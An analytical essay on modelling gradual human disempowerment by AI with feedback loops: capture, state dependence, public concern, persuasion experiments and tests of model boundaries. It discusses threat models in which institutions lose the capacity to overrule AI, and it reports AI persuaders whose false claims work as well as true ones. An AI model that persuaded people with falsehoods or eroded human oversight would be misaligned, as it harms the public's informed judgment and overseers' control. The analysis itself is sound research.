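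WillPetillo and colleagues add two less obvious forms of capture. When companies promise to regulate themselves, politicians may see less need for binding rules, although the companies' own standards may be low. Companies can also redefine "safety" as dealing with minor problems, which satisfies public demand without reducing the serious risks. Both would look like a stronger response in a model that measured regulation by counting announcements.

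*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how capture could begin without much lobbying. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they create a separate legal regime to speed up AI. This helps AI companies take over other industries. The companies then become part of the national security apparatus, and may be able to paralyse a country by denying it access to important software. Carvalho calls this a tail risk and says it depends on whether the leading companies can keep competitors out. A modeller who included it would therefore need a variable for market concentration.

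### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments can also neglect people without any company persuading them to. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so has little reason to serve its citizens. A modeller would have to turn this argument into several links:

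| From | To | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation in the economy | Share of state revenue that comes from people's work | Down |
| Delegation in public offices | The state's need for human officials | Down |
| Automated police and weapons | The state's need for human police and soldiers | Down |
| Politicians' use of AI advice | Citizens' influence on decisions | Down |
| The state's need for its citizens | Its responsiveness to them | Up |
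| AI companies' wealth | Their influence on policy | Up |
| Responsiveness to citizens | Laws that limit delegation | Up |
| Laws that limit delegation | Delegation | Down |

"Up" means that an increase in the first variable increases the second, and "down" means that it decreases the second. Without the last two rows, the links from delegation through dependence to responsiveness form a one-way chain. Citizens lose influence as AI spreads, but their loss of influence doesn't make AI spread faster, so the loss is externally driven. The argument can support a claim that disempowerment reinforces itself only if responsiveness also affects delegation.

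The two-variable model from earlier can show what difference this makes. Delegation, D, approaches the level people want with a delay of two years. Suppose a law halves that level and people's work supplies a share 1 − D of state revenue. AI capability, K, starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 and later returns to 0.6.

| What decides the law | D at first | D while K is 0.9 | D after K returns to 0.6 | Verdict |
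|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, switched off | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Externally driven |
| Lever, switched on | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Externally driven |
| Response: the law permits a share 1 − D of the delegation people want | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 | Externally driven |
| Dependence: the state repeals the law when work supplies under 60 percent of revenue | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Triggered and self-sustaining |

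In the last row, delegation starts rising towards 0.45 and passes 0.4 after 2.2 years. At that point work supplies less than 60 percent of revenue, so the state drops the law and delegation climbs to 0.9. When AI gets worse again, delegation falls only to 0.6, where work supplies 40 percent of revenue, and the state still has no reason to restore the law. If K had come back down within two years, the law would have survived.

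The result depends on the threshold of 60 percent, which is invented. If the state's protection weakened only gradually as its revenue changed, the loop might merely amplify the outside push. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the direction of these links but do not specify their shape, and the conclusion can depend on that shape.

### Objections to the argument from dependence

Norway is an obvious counterexample. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Norway, which spends its petroleum wealth on social services, with Equatorial Guinea, where oil revenue barely reaches ordinary people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so strong institutions may protect citizens even after the source of the state's income changes. A modeller could represent this by making the state's responsiveness to citizens a stock that declines slowly. But Norway isn't a complete test, because oil never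 replaced its teachers, soldiers and other workers, and the state still needs and taxes them.

The comparison with oil states can also confuse welfare with influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which repeats Kulveit and colleagues' argument, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi citizens have received generous public services while having almost no say in who governs them. Their situation is better evidence for disempowerment than the poverty claim suggests, because it shows that a state can provide for people who cannot control it. A model that measures influence by income or public spending would not capture this lack of control.

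A deeper disagreement is about why states began to serve ordinary people. Carvalho writes that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. The Uehiro Oxford Institute similarly traces democratic rights to organised struggle, which relied on strikes, elites' fear of revolution and policies that supported full employment. If they are right, the state's loss of tax revenue may matter less than ordinary people's loss of the power to disrupt.

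Job losses could at first strengthen the state's response, because angry unemployed people may frighten a government even if they pay no tax. The response would weaken later, once automated police could contain unrest and strikes no longer stopped production. A model that tied the response to tax revenue alone would show it declining steadily, and could miss the period when reform was easiest. Carvalho expects the dependence between elites and workers to break eventually, which would leave elites no incentive to support a basic income.

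Unemployment can also damage the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that accountable governments should react early to economic change, but also that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, when Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain during the eurozone crisis. The link from unemployment to protective policy may therefore be positive at moderate levels of unemployment and negative at high ones, which a single linear coefficient could not represent.

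A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still need their votes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support and can use AI to shape what people want. These elites push society towards division because a small shift in opinion can then change the majority, and cheaper persuasion speeds this up. When two elites compete, the effect is less certain and can reverse. So the need for votes protects citizens' influence only to the extent that they form their own opinions.

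Governments might also create a new way of depending on their citizens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses a tax on AI services with rebates, and an arrangement that would give citizens leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold their labour. In a model, this arrangement would add a link from citizens' leverage to government responsiveness that remains after their jobs are gone. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to care. But a government that has lost its reason to care could repeal the tax or spend the money on itself, so acting early helps only if the law is hard to undo. The tax would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which is the original concern.

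### What the record of 2025 and 2026 can settle

There is recent evidence for a response as well as for capture, most of it from the United States:

| Date | Event | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States can still respond |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its AI law from February to June 2026 | A slower response |
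| August 2025 | Investors and AI executives launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million | Industry influence on elections |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | A response |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | A weaker response |
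| February 2026 | Anthropic gives $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation | Industry money can also support rules |
| September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | Either |

The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord belongs to a balancing loop if it prepares the way for binding rules, but if it removes the pressure for them, it is the kind of capture that WillPetillo and colleagues describe. A modeller can't tell which from the accord's text and will have to see what follows.

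California's law is similarly ambiguous. It added regulation, taking the number of laws from zero to one, but it was a retreat from the stricter bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Political spending shows that companies want to influence policy, but not how much policy changes per dollar. Anthropic's donation also shows that not all of the money supports the same side.

The delay from incident to rule is hardly better known. In mid-2025 there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, so researchers could not agree which event marks the start of the delay. California took about 20 months from the introduction of the vetoed bill to the signing of SB 53, but no single incident prompted either bill. Governments can also act much faster. A Times Higher Education article describes the US government suspending foreign nationals' access to an Anthropic model on national security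 grounds, which forced the company to take the model offline, although the article endorses the view that AI moves in weeks while policy moves in years. The suspension was an executive decision and needed no new law.

It may help to have separate variables for executive action, which is fast but which the next administration can reverse, and legislation, which is slower but lasts longer. A bill that has only been announced should count as political pressure and not yet as a limit on AI. One example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, cited in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments.

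The record is too short to estimate the strength of these links. Suppose a modeller finds eight independent decisions and judges that five tightened the rules. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying share of tightening decisions runs from about 24 to 91 percent, so she can't be confident that most decisions tighten the rules. Real decisions are less informative, because they influence one another and differ greatly in importance.

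The record shows that policy changes within a year or two and that both kinds of pressure exist. That is enough reason to make policy endogenous and include both links in a 20-year model of a large country. The modeller should then try strengths for these links on either side of the point where growth levels off, instead of treating one value as realistic.

The record contains almost no evidence about the effects of the state's dependence on its citizens, because that dependence has barely changed. Governments in 2026 still rely largely on taxes from people's work, and they still need people to staff their offices and armies. Even a perfect record of AI legislation since 2025 would not show how a state behaves once it can function without its citizens' taxes and work.

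## Public opinion: left out, fed in or explained

Harm leads to policy only if people notice it, object to it and blame somebody who can act. A modeller who makes policy respond to harm has therefore assumed something about public opinion, even if the model has no variable for it.

| Treatment | Simplest form | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | No variable | People do not react to what happens to them |
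| Exogenous | A constant, or a series fixed in advance | People react, but not to the events in the model |
| Endogenous | A stock of concern that rises and fades | The modeller can say what worries people, how long the worry lasts and what it changes |

Suppose half of a country's office workers lose their jobs in the eighth year of a simulation. If the modeller has left out public opinion, everybody else adopts AI in the ninth year as if nothing had happened. This is a strong assumption about how people behave. The omission does little harm in a model of how fast hospitals replace their scheduling software, because few voters will hear about the change.

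As a compromise between leaving opinion out and explaining it, a modeller can feed it in by taking a series from a poll or writing a backlash into the scenario for 2030. People's worry about AI then doesn't depend on what they experience in the model. If she tests a law that halves delegation to AI, they stay as worried as before.

She may also settle the result by accident, because it depends on the growth rate she enters for concern. In version B of the two-variable model, where delegation pays for better AI, delegation grows by 21.1 percent a year. An outside series of concern that starts small will eventually stop mattering if it grows more slowly than this, and will eventually end the growth in delegation if it grows faster.

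### A stock of concern

To explain opinion, the modeller needs to know what raises concern, how it fades and what it can change. Adding concern, C, to version B shows why all three matter. C is on the same scale as delegation, so a C of 0.1 lowers the share of tasks people want to delegate by 0.1.

dD/dt = (K − C − D)/T

dC/dt = aD − C/F

dK/dt = rD

Delegation creates concern at rate a. F is the time it takes for 63 percent of the concern to fade if nothing renews it. As before, T is two years and r is 0.3 a year. All the numbers are invented.

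| Effect of delegation on concern, a | How long concern lasts, F | Long-run growth of delegation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opinion left out) | – | 21.1% a year | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 18.7% a year | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 14.5% a year | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 7.5% a year | 9.3 years |
| 0.5 | For ever | Growth ends | None |
| −0.2 | 2 years | 24.5% a year | 2.8 years |

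In the last row, using AI makes people more comfortable with it, so the loop through opinion becomes a reinforcing one.

If concern fades at all, and its only effect is to make people use less AI, it cannot end the growth in this model. If delegation held steady, concern would level off too, and the remaining delegation would keep funding better AI. Concern builds until people want no AI only if it never fades.

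The result is different if concern affects the supply of AI, for instance because worried citizens block data centres or frighten investors. Suppose that concern subtracts sC from the yearly increase in capability and doesn't affect people's use of AI. If concern lasts two years, growth ends once s reaches 0.3. So the modeller has to decide which variable concern affects, as well as how strongly.

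### The missing public

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress and include only feedback that makes the risk worse, leaving out balancing loops of this kind. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a related one from Kasirzadeh (2024). Her paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

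Jedlička's first complaint is that people in these scenarios do not interpret what is happening to them. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, he writes, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. A modeller can represent this by making public concern depend on perceived harm, which newspapers and politicians can raise or lower while the actual harm stays the same.

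He also misses organised resistance and open conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for protection from AI, and some opponents have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Jedlička expects that people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work to it could form separate political blocs.

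These examples are better evidence that a balancing loop exists than that it is strong. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also says a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

His charge of one-sided feedback is too strong as applied to Kulveit and colleagues. They name elections, strikes, boycotts, protest, revolution and soldiers' refusal to follow orders as checks on institutions. They also say that societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" to harms such as spam and social media addiction. All of these are balancing loops. They then argue that AI weakens these checks by letting firms replace strikers and states suppress unrest. But they do not estimate how strong the checks would be while most police officers are still human.

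The charge fits Kasirzadeh's statement of her hypothesis better. In that statement, disruptions reduce society's resilience, failures then amplify one another through feedback loops, and nothing rebuilds resilience. If a society started with 100 points of resilience and lost five a year, its resilience would run out in 20 years. If people responded to each year's harm with reforms that restored four points, its resilience would last 100 years, and if the reforms restored all five, it would never run out.

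Kulveit and colleagues' best reply to Jedlička is that people may not be able to use their opinions against AI. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing public opinion, and states may gain unprecedented influence over culture. Even an angry public may achieve little if the state no longer needs its cooperation.

In the model above, the first part of this reply means a smaller a or a shorter F, and the second means a smaller s. If people got used to AI sooner, so that concern lasted two years instead of ten, delegation would grow almost twice as fast, even if nobody persuaded them to like AI.

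Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, leaving societies less time to develop defences. A model that included both claims would need a delay for each.

### Why the sign is uncertain

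Jedlička discusses how more AI in daily life can make people either more hostile to it or more attached to it. According to reactance theory in psychology, people who feel they are losing a freedom try to win it back, so they may resist AI that watches them or tells them what to do. But people also form bonds with machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and drew comfort from them while their mothers were away.

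If the two effects are equally common, a model with one stock of concern can be badly wrong. Suppose using AI makes half the population more worried about it and the other half more favourable to it by the same amount. Average concern stays at zero, so the simulated society looks calm even though it is splitting in two. A modeller who expects this needs at least two groups and an equation for how people move between them. Jedlička adds that polarisation may start to reinforce itself once it passes a threshold.

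Habituation can end a backlash even if nobody changes sides, because people may react to how much AI has spread recently rather than to how much of it there is. Suppose AI stops improving when K is 0.6, in the row of the table where concern lasts two years. If concern depends on the level of delegation, it holds delegation at 0.3 permanently. If instead only increases in delegation raise concern, concern fades and delegation eventually reaches 0.6. The two assumptions could be hard to tell apart during a few years of steady growth.

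Concern can also arise before the harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for cases where people expect a technological breakthrough so strongly that their reaction changes the course of AI, whether or not the breakthrough happens. People who expect superintelligence could therefore react in ways that prevent it. To include this, the modeller would make concern depend on the capability people expect as well as on the delegation they have seen. The direction of the effect is again uncertain, since the same expectation can lead a government to restrict AI or to race to develop it.

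### What AI persuasion can do

Experiments can test whether AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

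A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The effects below are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

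The debaters had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

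In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight.

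The fading may be the most useful result for a modeller. If the effect shrank at a constant rate over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months. Given the uncertainty in the 1.9 points, the halving time could be anywhere from two to five months. At the central rate, one such conversation a year would shift a person's opinion by 5.6 points on average. With one a month, adding the effects together would give a shift of 67 points. Most people don't have that much room left on the scale, so the effects cannot simply add up. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

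The experiments don't show how far AI can move mass opinion. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and nobody argued the other side. If 2 percent of a population had one such conversation a year, the national average would move by about a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness. They also tested views on British policy, not AI, a subject on which people might trust an AI system less.

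Their results do support an arrow from AI capability to opinion. Which way opinion shifts depends on who instructs the AI, and opponents of a data centre could use the same software as its developer. The arrow becomes part of a reinforcing loop if AI persuasion helps AI companies more than it helps their critics. Hackenburg and colleagues write that this could happen if the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

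### A climate model with the public inside it

Climate research has the most developed precedent for explaining public opinion within a model. Most climate models take policy and emissions as given. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) built a model that computes both. They chose its eight feedback processes at a four-day workshop, then checked them against research in fields from psychology to engineering.

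The model divides the public into supporters of climate policy, opponents and people who are neutral. People tend to adopt the opinions common in their social circle. Their minds can also be changed by unusual weather, a new law that signals what society approves of, or a neighbour who has made a costly change to her life. Public support gradually raises the price of carbon, though political institutions resist change. Each increase can also create groups that lobby for the next one, or provoke groups to lobby against it. A higher carbon price cuts emissions and encourages the use of clean technology, which becomes cheaper as it is used more. Emissions warm the planet, which affects the weather that people notice.

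Many of these links have no measured strength. Moore and colleagues therefore ran the opinion and policy parts 20,000 times with different values, and gave more weight to the values that best reproduced polls and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. They then ran the whole model 100,000 times, each time to 2100, and sorted the runs into five pathways.

| Pathway | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What distinguishes it |
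|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual values |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads quickly and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Clean technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People get used to the warming and politics responds slowly |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | The public is divided and politics responds slowly |

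The parameters that mattered most were how strongly people influence one another's opinions, how separate the opinion groups are, how readily political institutions respond, how people perceive the changing climate, and how well clean technology works. Individual changes in behaviour rarely distinguished one pathway from another. Lead author Frances Moore says in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that a small change in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes tip the whole system.

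Leaving out even a weak link can also change the model's results. In one set of runs, a very small effect of weather on opinion gave a substantially different outcome from no effect. In another set, strengthening that effect produced more opponents of climate policy. People in those runs compared the weather only with the previous eight years, and opponents took every cold spell as proof that they were right. Moore and colleagues chose these settings to show that such behaviour is possible, not because they thought it likely. The polls suggested that perceptions of the climate have had only a small effect on opinion.

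Some of this carries over to AI better than the rest:

| Link in the climate model | Counterpart for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt the opinions around them | The same | Probably, although some of the voices around them may be chatbots |
| Warming changes opinion | Job losses and accidents change opinion | Partly, because there is no thermometer for loss of influence |
| Climate policy creates industries that want more of it | AI rules create work for auditors and safety companies | Weakly, if those industries stay small beside the one they check |
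| Use makes clean technology cheaper | Use makes AI better and cheaper | With the opposite effect, because it strengthens what the policy restrains |

The fourth row is a reason not to borrow the climate model's fairly hopeful results. In that model, a successful policy makes alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper, which makes the next step easier. Limits on AI have no obvious similar effect that would make further limits easier.

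A more serious difference concerns the state. Moore and colleagues keep each parameter constant within a run and note that they did not explore how political institutions might evolve. In their model, past policy can make further change easier or harder, but politicians always need voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear most that this need will disappear. A modeller who copied the structure for AI would have to let delegation to AI reduce the influence of public opinion on policy. Otherwise, she would rule out political disempowerment from the start.

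### From polls to data centres

Jedlička cites surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2025 and YouGov in 2026, among others, as evidence that the public is in conflict over AI. A modeler can use such polls to set the starting level of concern, but they are much weaker evidence of what causes it.

Pollsters can measure change by repeating a question with the same wording, but two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points by chance. If both concern and AI use rise between the polls, use may have raised concern, or news coverage may have raised both. Moore and colleagues had eight years of polls from nine countries and still learned little about how politics responds to opinion. Polls on AI from 2025 and 2026 measure only one change, which a modeller can reproduce with almost any combination of a and F.

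Interviews with the same people before and after an event would help more. Suppose a large employer in one town replaces its call centre with AI. If concern rises by ten points in that town and by two in similar towns, the event probably added about eight. If five of those eight points remain a year later, the modeller also has a first estimate of how quickly concern fades.

Local opposition to data centres can be used to test the next two links, from public opinion to official decisions and from those decisions to computing capacity. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in early 2026 because of local opposition, which suggests that the first link exists. A rising number of cancellations would not by itself show that this link is getting stronger, because developers may also be proposing more projects. Some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of electricity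 or money.

A fairer comparison would be between councils that approved a project by one vote and councils that rejected a similar project by one vote. The two groups probably differ little in other ways, so a lasting difference in what developers build there would be good evidence that the decision mattered.

Why residents object also matters to a modeller. If they object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, building data centres provokes the opposition directly. This is also a balancing loop, but it does not pass through concern about AI, and it would weaken if developers moved to empty land or built quieter sites. Moving a data centre would not satisfy residents who object to what AI is doing to jobs.

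The last link, to total computing capacity, is the hardest to establish because developers can build elsewhere. If opposition stops 20 of 100 equal projects and developers complete 15 of those elsewhere a year late, planned capacity falls by 20 percent for a year but by only 5 percent permanently. A modeller who treated all 20 as permanent losses would overstate the effect of opinion on capability by a factor of four.

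## Testing a boundary and reporting it

A modeller who has decided how to treat capability, policy and opinion has made more choices than she can defend with evidence, but she can at least test which of them matter. The basic method is to change the boundary, run the model again and see whether the conclusion still holds.

Jay Forrester and Peter Senge set out the standard tests in 1980. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* counts 17 of them, in three groups that cover a model's structure, its behaviour and its policy implications. Sterman's textbook of 2000 condensed them to 12. Forrester and Senge included a test of "boundary adequacy" in all three groups, so a modeller who doubts an exogenous variable should ask three things:

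1. To explain this variable, would the model need variables or links that it lacks?
2. Would the model behave differently if it computed the variable?
3. Would the policies she is comparing come out in a different order?

### A boundary can pass one test and fail another

Version A of the two-variable model, which takes AI capability from an outside trend, falls short on the test of structure. To explain capability, it would need at least one more equation and probably a variable for investors' expectations. It still passes the test of behaviour, because it can match version B's delegation in every year.

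To test the ranking of policies, suppose a government can either pass a law that halves the delegation people seek or make developers withdraw their best systems, which causes a one-time 60 percent drop in capability. In version A, capability then grows at its old rate from the lower level. The table shows delegation after ten years as a multiple of its starting level.

| Version | No policy | Law that halves delegation sought | One-off withdrawal |
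|---|---|---|---|
| A, capability from outside | 8.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| B, delegation pays for capability | 8.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The withdrawal is the better policy in version A but the worse one in version B. In version B, people cut back on delegation only gradually after the withdrawal, and in the meantime their spending helps developers rebuild. The law reduces that spending every year. A modeller who compared only the runs without a policy would think the boundary was harmless, and might recommend the weaker policy.

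### Cutting, restoring and replacing links

A modeller can cut a link without changing the ordinary run by saving the path a variable follows in that run and using it in one equation as a fixed series. If a policy then has a different effect, the reason must be that the equation no longer responds to changes in the variable. Richardson imagined the same substitution for the population of Forrester's city. Setting the link to zero is quicker, but it also changes the ordinary run, so the modeller can't tell how much of the difference comes from the lost response.

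A modeler restores a link by taking an entry from the excluded column of her boundary chart and writing the simplest equation that could connect it to the model. She should probably start with the links her critics mention most often.

She can also replace a fixed series with an equation partway through a run. In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, Sterman (1983) describes a model of the American economy and its energy supply from 1950 to 2050. The model's only exogenous variables are population, technical progress and OPEC's oil price. The oil price follows historical data until 1982, and the model computes it from then on.

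A model of AI could use measured capability up to 2026 and an equation afterwards. The modeller would have to check that the equation's growth rate in 2026 matches the measured one. If it doesn't, delegation will speed up or slow down that year only because the method changed.

Modelers may also be tempted to use exogenous series to improve a poor fit. Real energy prices fell by over 30 percent between 1950 and 1970, and Sterman's model missed much of that fall. He could have corrected this by assuming faster technical progress in the energy sector, but he chose not to. The extra progress would have been exogenous and would have made it harder to see what the model could explain by itself. His choice seems right for a model of long-term policy, though Sterman says such tuning would be appropriate for short-term forecasts.

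### Varying the numbers does not test the boundary

Many modellers test a result by varying the model's parameters. This shows whether the result depends on those values, but it cannot reveal what the equations leave out.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will lose the ability to overrule AI because they chase visible crises and neglect slow problems. Human deliberation looks slow in a crisis, so institutions hand more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice making decisions and become less able to object to the AI's.

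In Sahoo's model, C is human decision-making capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Each year

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

A second equation raises D when capacity falls, which creates a reinforcing loop. D also rises with "salience", the degree to which AI-run media amplify alarming events. Sahoo reports when capacity falls past a point of no return under three sets of loss rates:

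| Scenario | Yearly loss from delegation | Yearly loss from disuse | Years until irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

The endpoint stays the same even when the timing varies. Sahoo calls this result robust and says it should give policymakers confidence in the paper's proposed redesign of institutions.

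If D stays at 1 and the capacity goes unused, C loses 17 percent a year, halving every 3.7 years and falling to 2 percent of its starting value after 20 years. Other positive rates would change only how fast C falls, because both terms in the equation are losses. The sensitivity analysis therefore could not have found a recovery.

The same applies to Sahoo's finding that standard remedies, such as registers where people can challenge AI's decisions, delay the point of no return to 25 to 35 years without changing the endpoint. A remedy that only lowers a loss rate can slow or stop the decline but not reverse it.

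A stock with no inflow can only fall, just as the café that never lost a customer could only grow. It falls whenever anything drains it, even without a feedback loop. In this equation, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is as permanent as one from 0.2 to 0.1, so there is no threshold at which losses become permanent. Sahoo expects one because rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with AI systems that already work well, so institutions would not do it. This is plausible, but the equation doesn't include it.

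Two of the paper's other claims also need more than this equation, because in it lost capacity never returns. Sahoo says that the system has two stable outcomes, and that institutions which start with high capacity can hold delegation down. But a state is stable only if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. In one figure caption, Sahoo also attributes a recovery in capacity to the full set of proposed reforms.

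The timings are also hard to reproduce because the text gives no number for the threshold. With full delegation and both sources of loss operating, no single threshold matches all three scenarios. A threshold at a quarter of full capacity matches them if delegation is the only source of loss.

### Adding the missing inflow

Suppose that institutions also train people, and each year restore a fraction p of the capacity they lack. With full delegation and unused capacity,

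C(t+1) = 0.83C(t) + p(1 − C(t))

The added term is not Sahoo's, and nobody has measured p. C now settles at p/(p + 0.17), where the yearly loss equals the yearly rebuilding.

| Rebuilding rate, p | Level at which C settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 |

A fall to 0.23 is still a severe loss. But if delegation ends after 20 years and people use their capacity again, C returns to 0.5 about eight years later, so the loss is externally driven.

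This test doesn't refute Sahoo, because it leaves out the effect of capacity on delegation. Suppose instead that institutions delegate everything while public outrage lasts and whenever capacity, C, is below 0.5, because by then they can no longer judge the alternatives. With p at 0.05, C drops below 0.5 in the fifth year of outrage. If the outrage ends after four years, C recovers. If it lasts for five, it triggers a self-sustaining loss, in which institutions keep delegating after the outrage ends and C settles at 0.23. If p is 0.17 or more, C never drops below 0.5, so institutions stop delegating everything when the outrage ends.

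So it matters a great deal how fast institutions can rebuild expertise, but Sahoo's calibration has no estimate of this. The studies behind the calibration measure how fast people and organisations lose skill, and some found much faster losses than the model assumes. In one experiment Sahoo cites, people who relied on AI became 10 to 15 percent worse at correcting it each month. That compounds to a loss of 72 to 86 percent over a year, far above the 15 percent in the aggressive scenario.

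The model also lacks a feedback loop that Sahoo's argument depends on. Sahoo criticises the standard remedies for treating outrage as an outside shock, when AI systems and people who profit from outrage help to produce it. But Sahoo acknowledges in the appendix that the model treats salience as exogenous too, so nothing that happens to institutions in the model can change how outraged the public is.

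### The dispute over World3

In the 1970s, modellers had a similar argument about missing flows. In their 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, Dennis Meadows and others at MIT used a model called World3 to warn that growth in population and industry could end in collapse before 2100.

*Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) traces World3 to an earlier model by Forrester, which had five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. All had an inflow and an outflow except natural resources, which could only run down. Forrester had a better reason to leave out an inflow for natural resources than Sahoo has for human capacity, because ore is not replenished, whereas people can relearn a skill. Forrester also left out how people's values might change once they saw the danger, and this change could have slowed the growth.

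The best-known criticism is *Models of doom* (1973), a book by Cole and others at the University of Sussex. They added steady technical progress to the model and argued that enough of it could overcome the limits or keep postponing them.

A simpler calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose the world has 100 units of a resource and now uses one unit a year, while output grows by 3 percent a year. Technical progress reduces the amount of the resource needed for each unit of output.

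| Yearly fall in resource needed per unit of output | Resource use | How long the resource lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows 3% a year | 46 years |
| 2% | Grows 1% a year | 69 years |
| 3% | Constant | 100 years |
| 4% | Falls 1% a year | For ever |

The shortage disappears once the rate of progress reaches somewhere between 3 and 4 percent. A modeller who takes that rate as an outside input can therefore decide the outcome by choosing it. Leaving progress out also decides the outcome, because it sets the rate to zero.

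*Models of doom* included a reply from the Limits authors. One of their main scenarios, which Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) summarise in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, also shows their approach to technology. It assumes exceptionally fast technical progress that the economy has to pay for. Technology delays the limits for a long time, until its rising cost reduces industrial output, though without a collapse. Progress with a cost is easier to defend than free progress every year, because the modeller has to say where the money comes from.

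The Sussex group also complained that small changes to World3 changed when the collapse happened. Starting the simulation in 1850 instead of 1900, for example, shifted it by 20 years. Guliyeva and colleagues, who largely side with the Limits authors, report the reply that anyone who moves the starting date must also refit the other numbers to history. The same advice is good for any boundary test, so if a new link spoils the model's fit to the past, the modeller should refit the model before comparing results.

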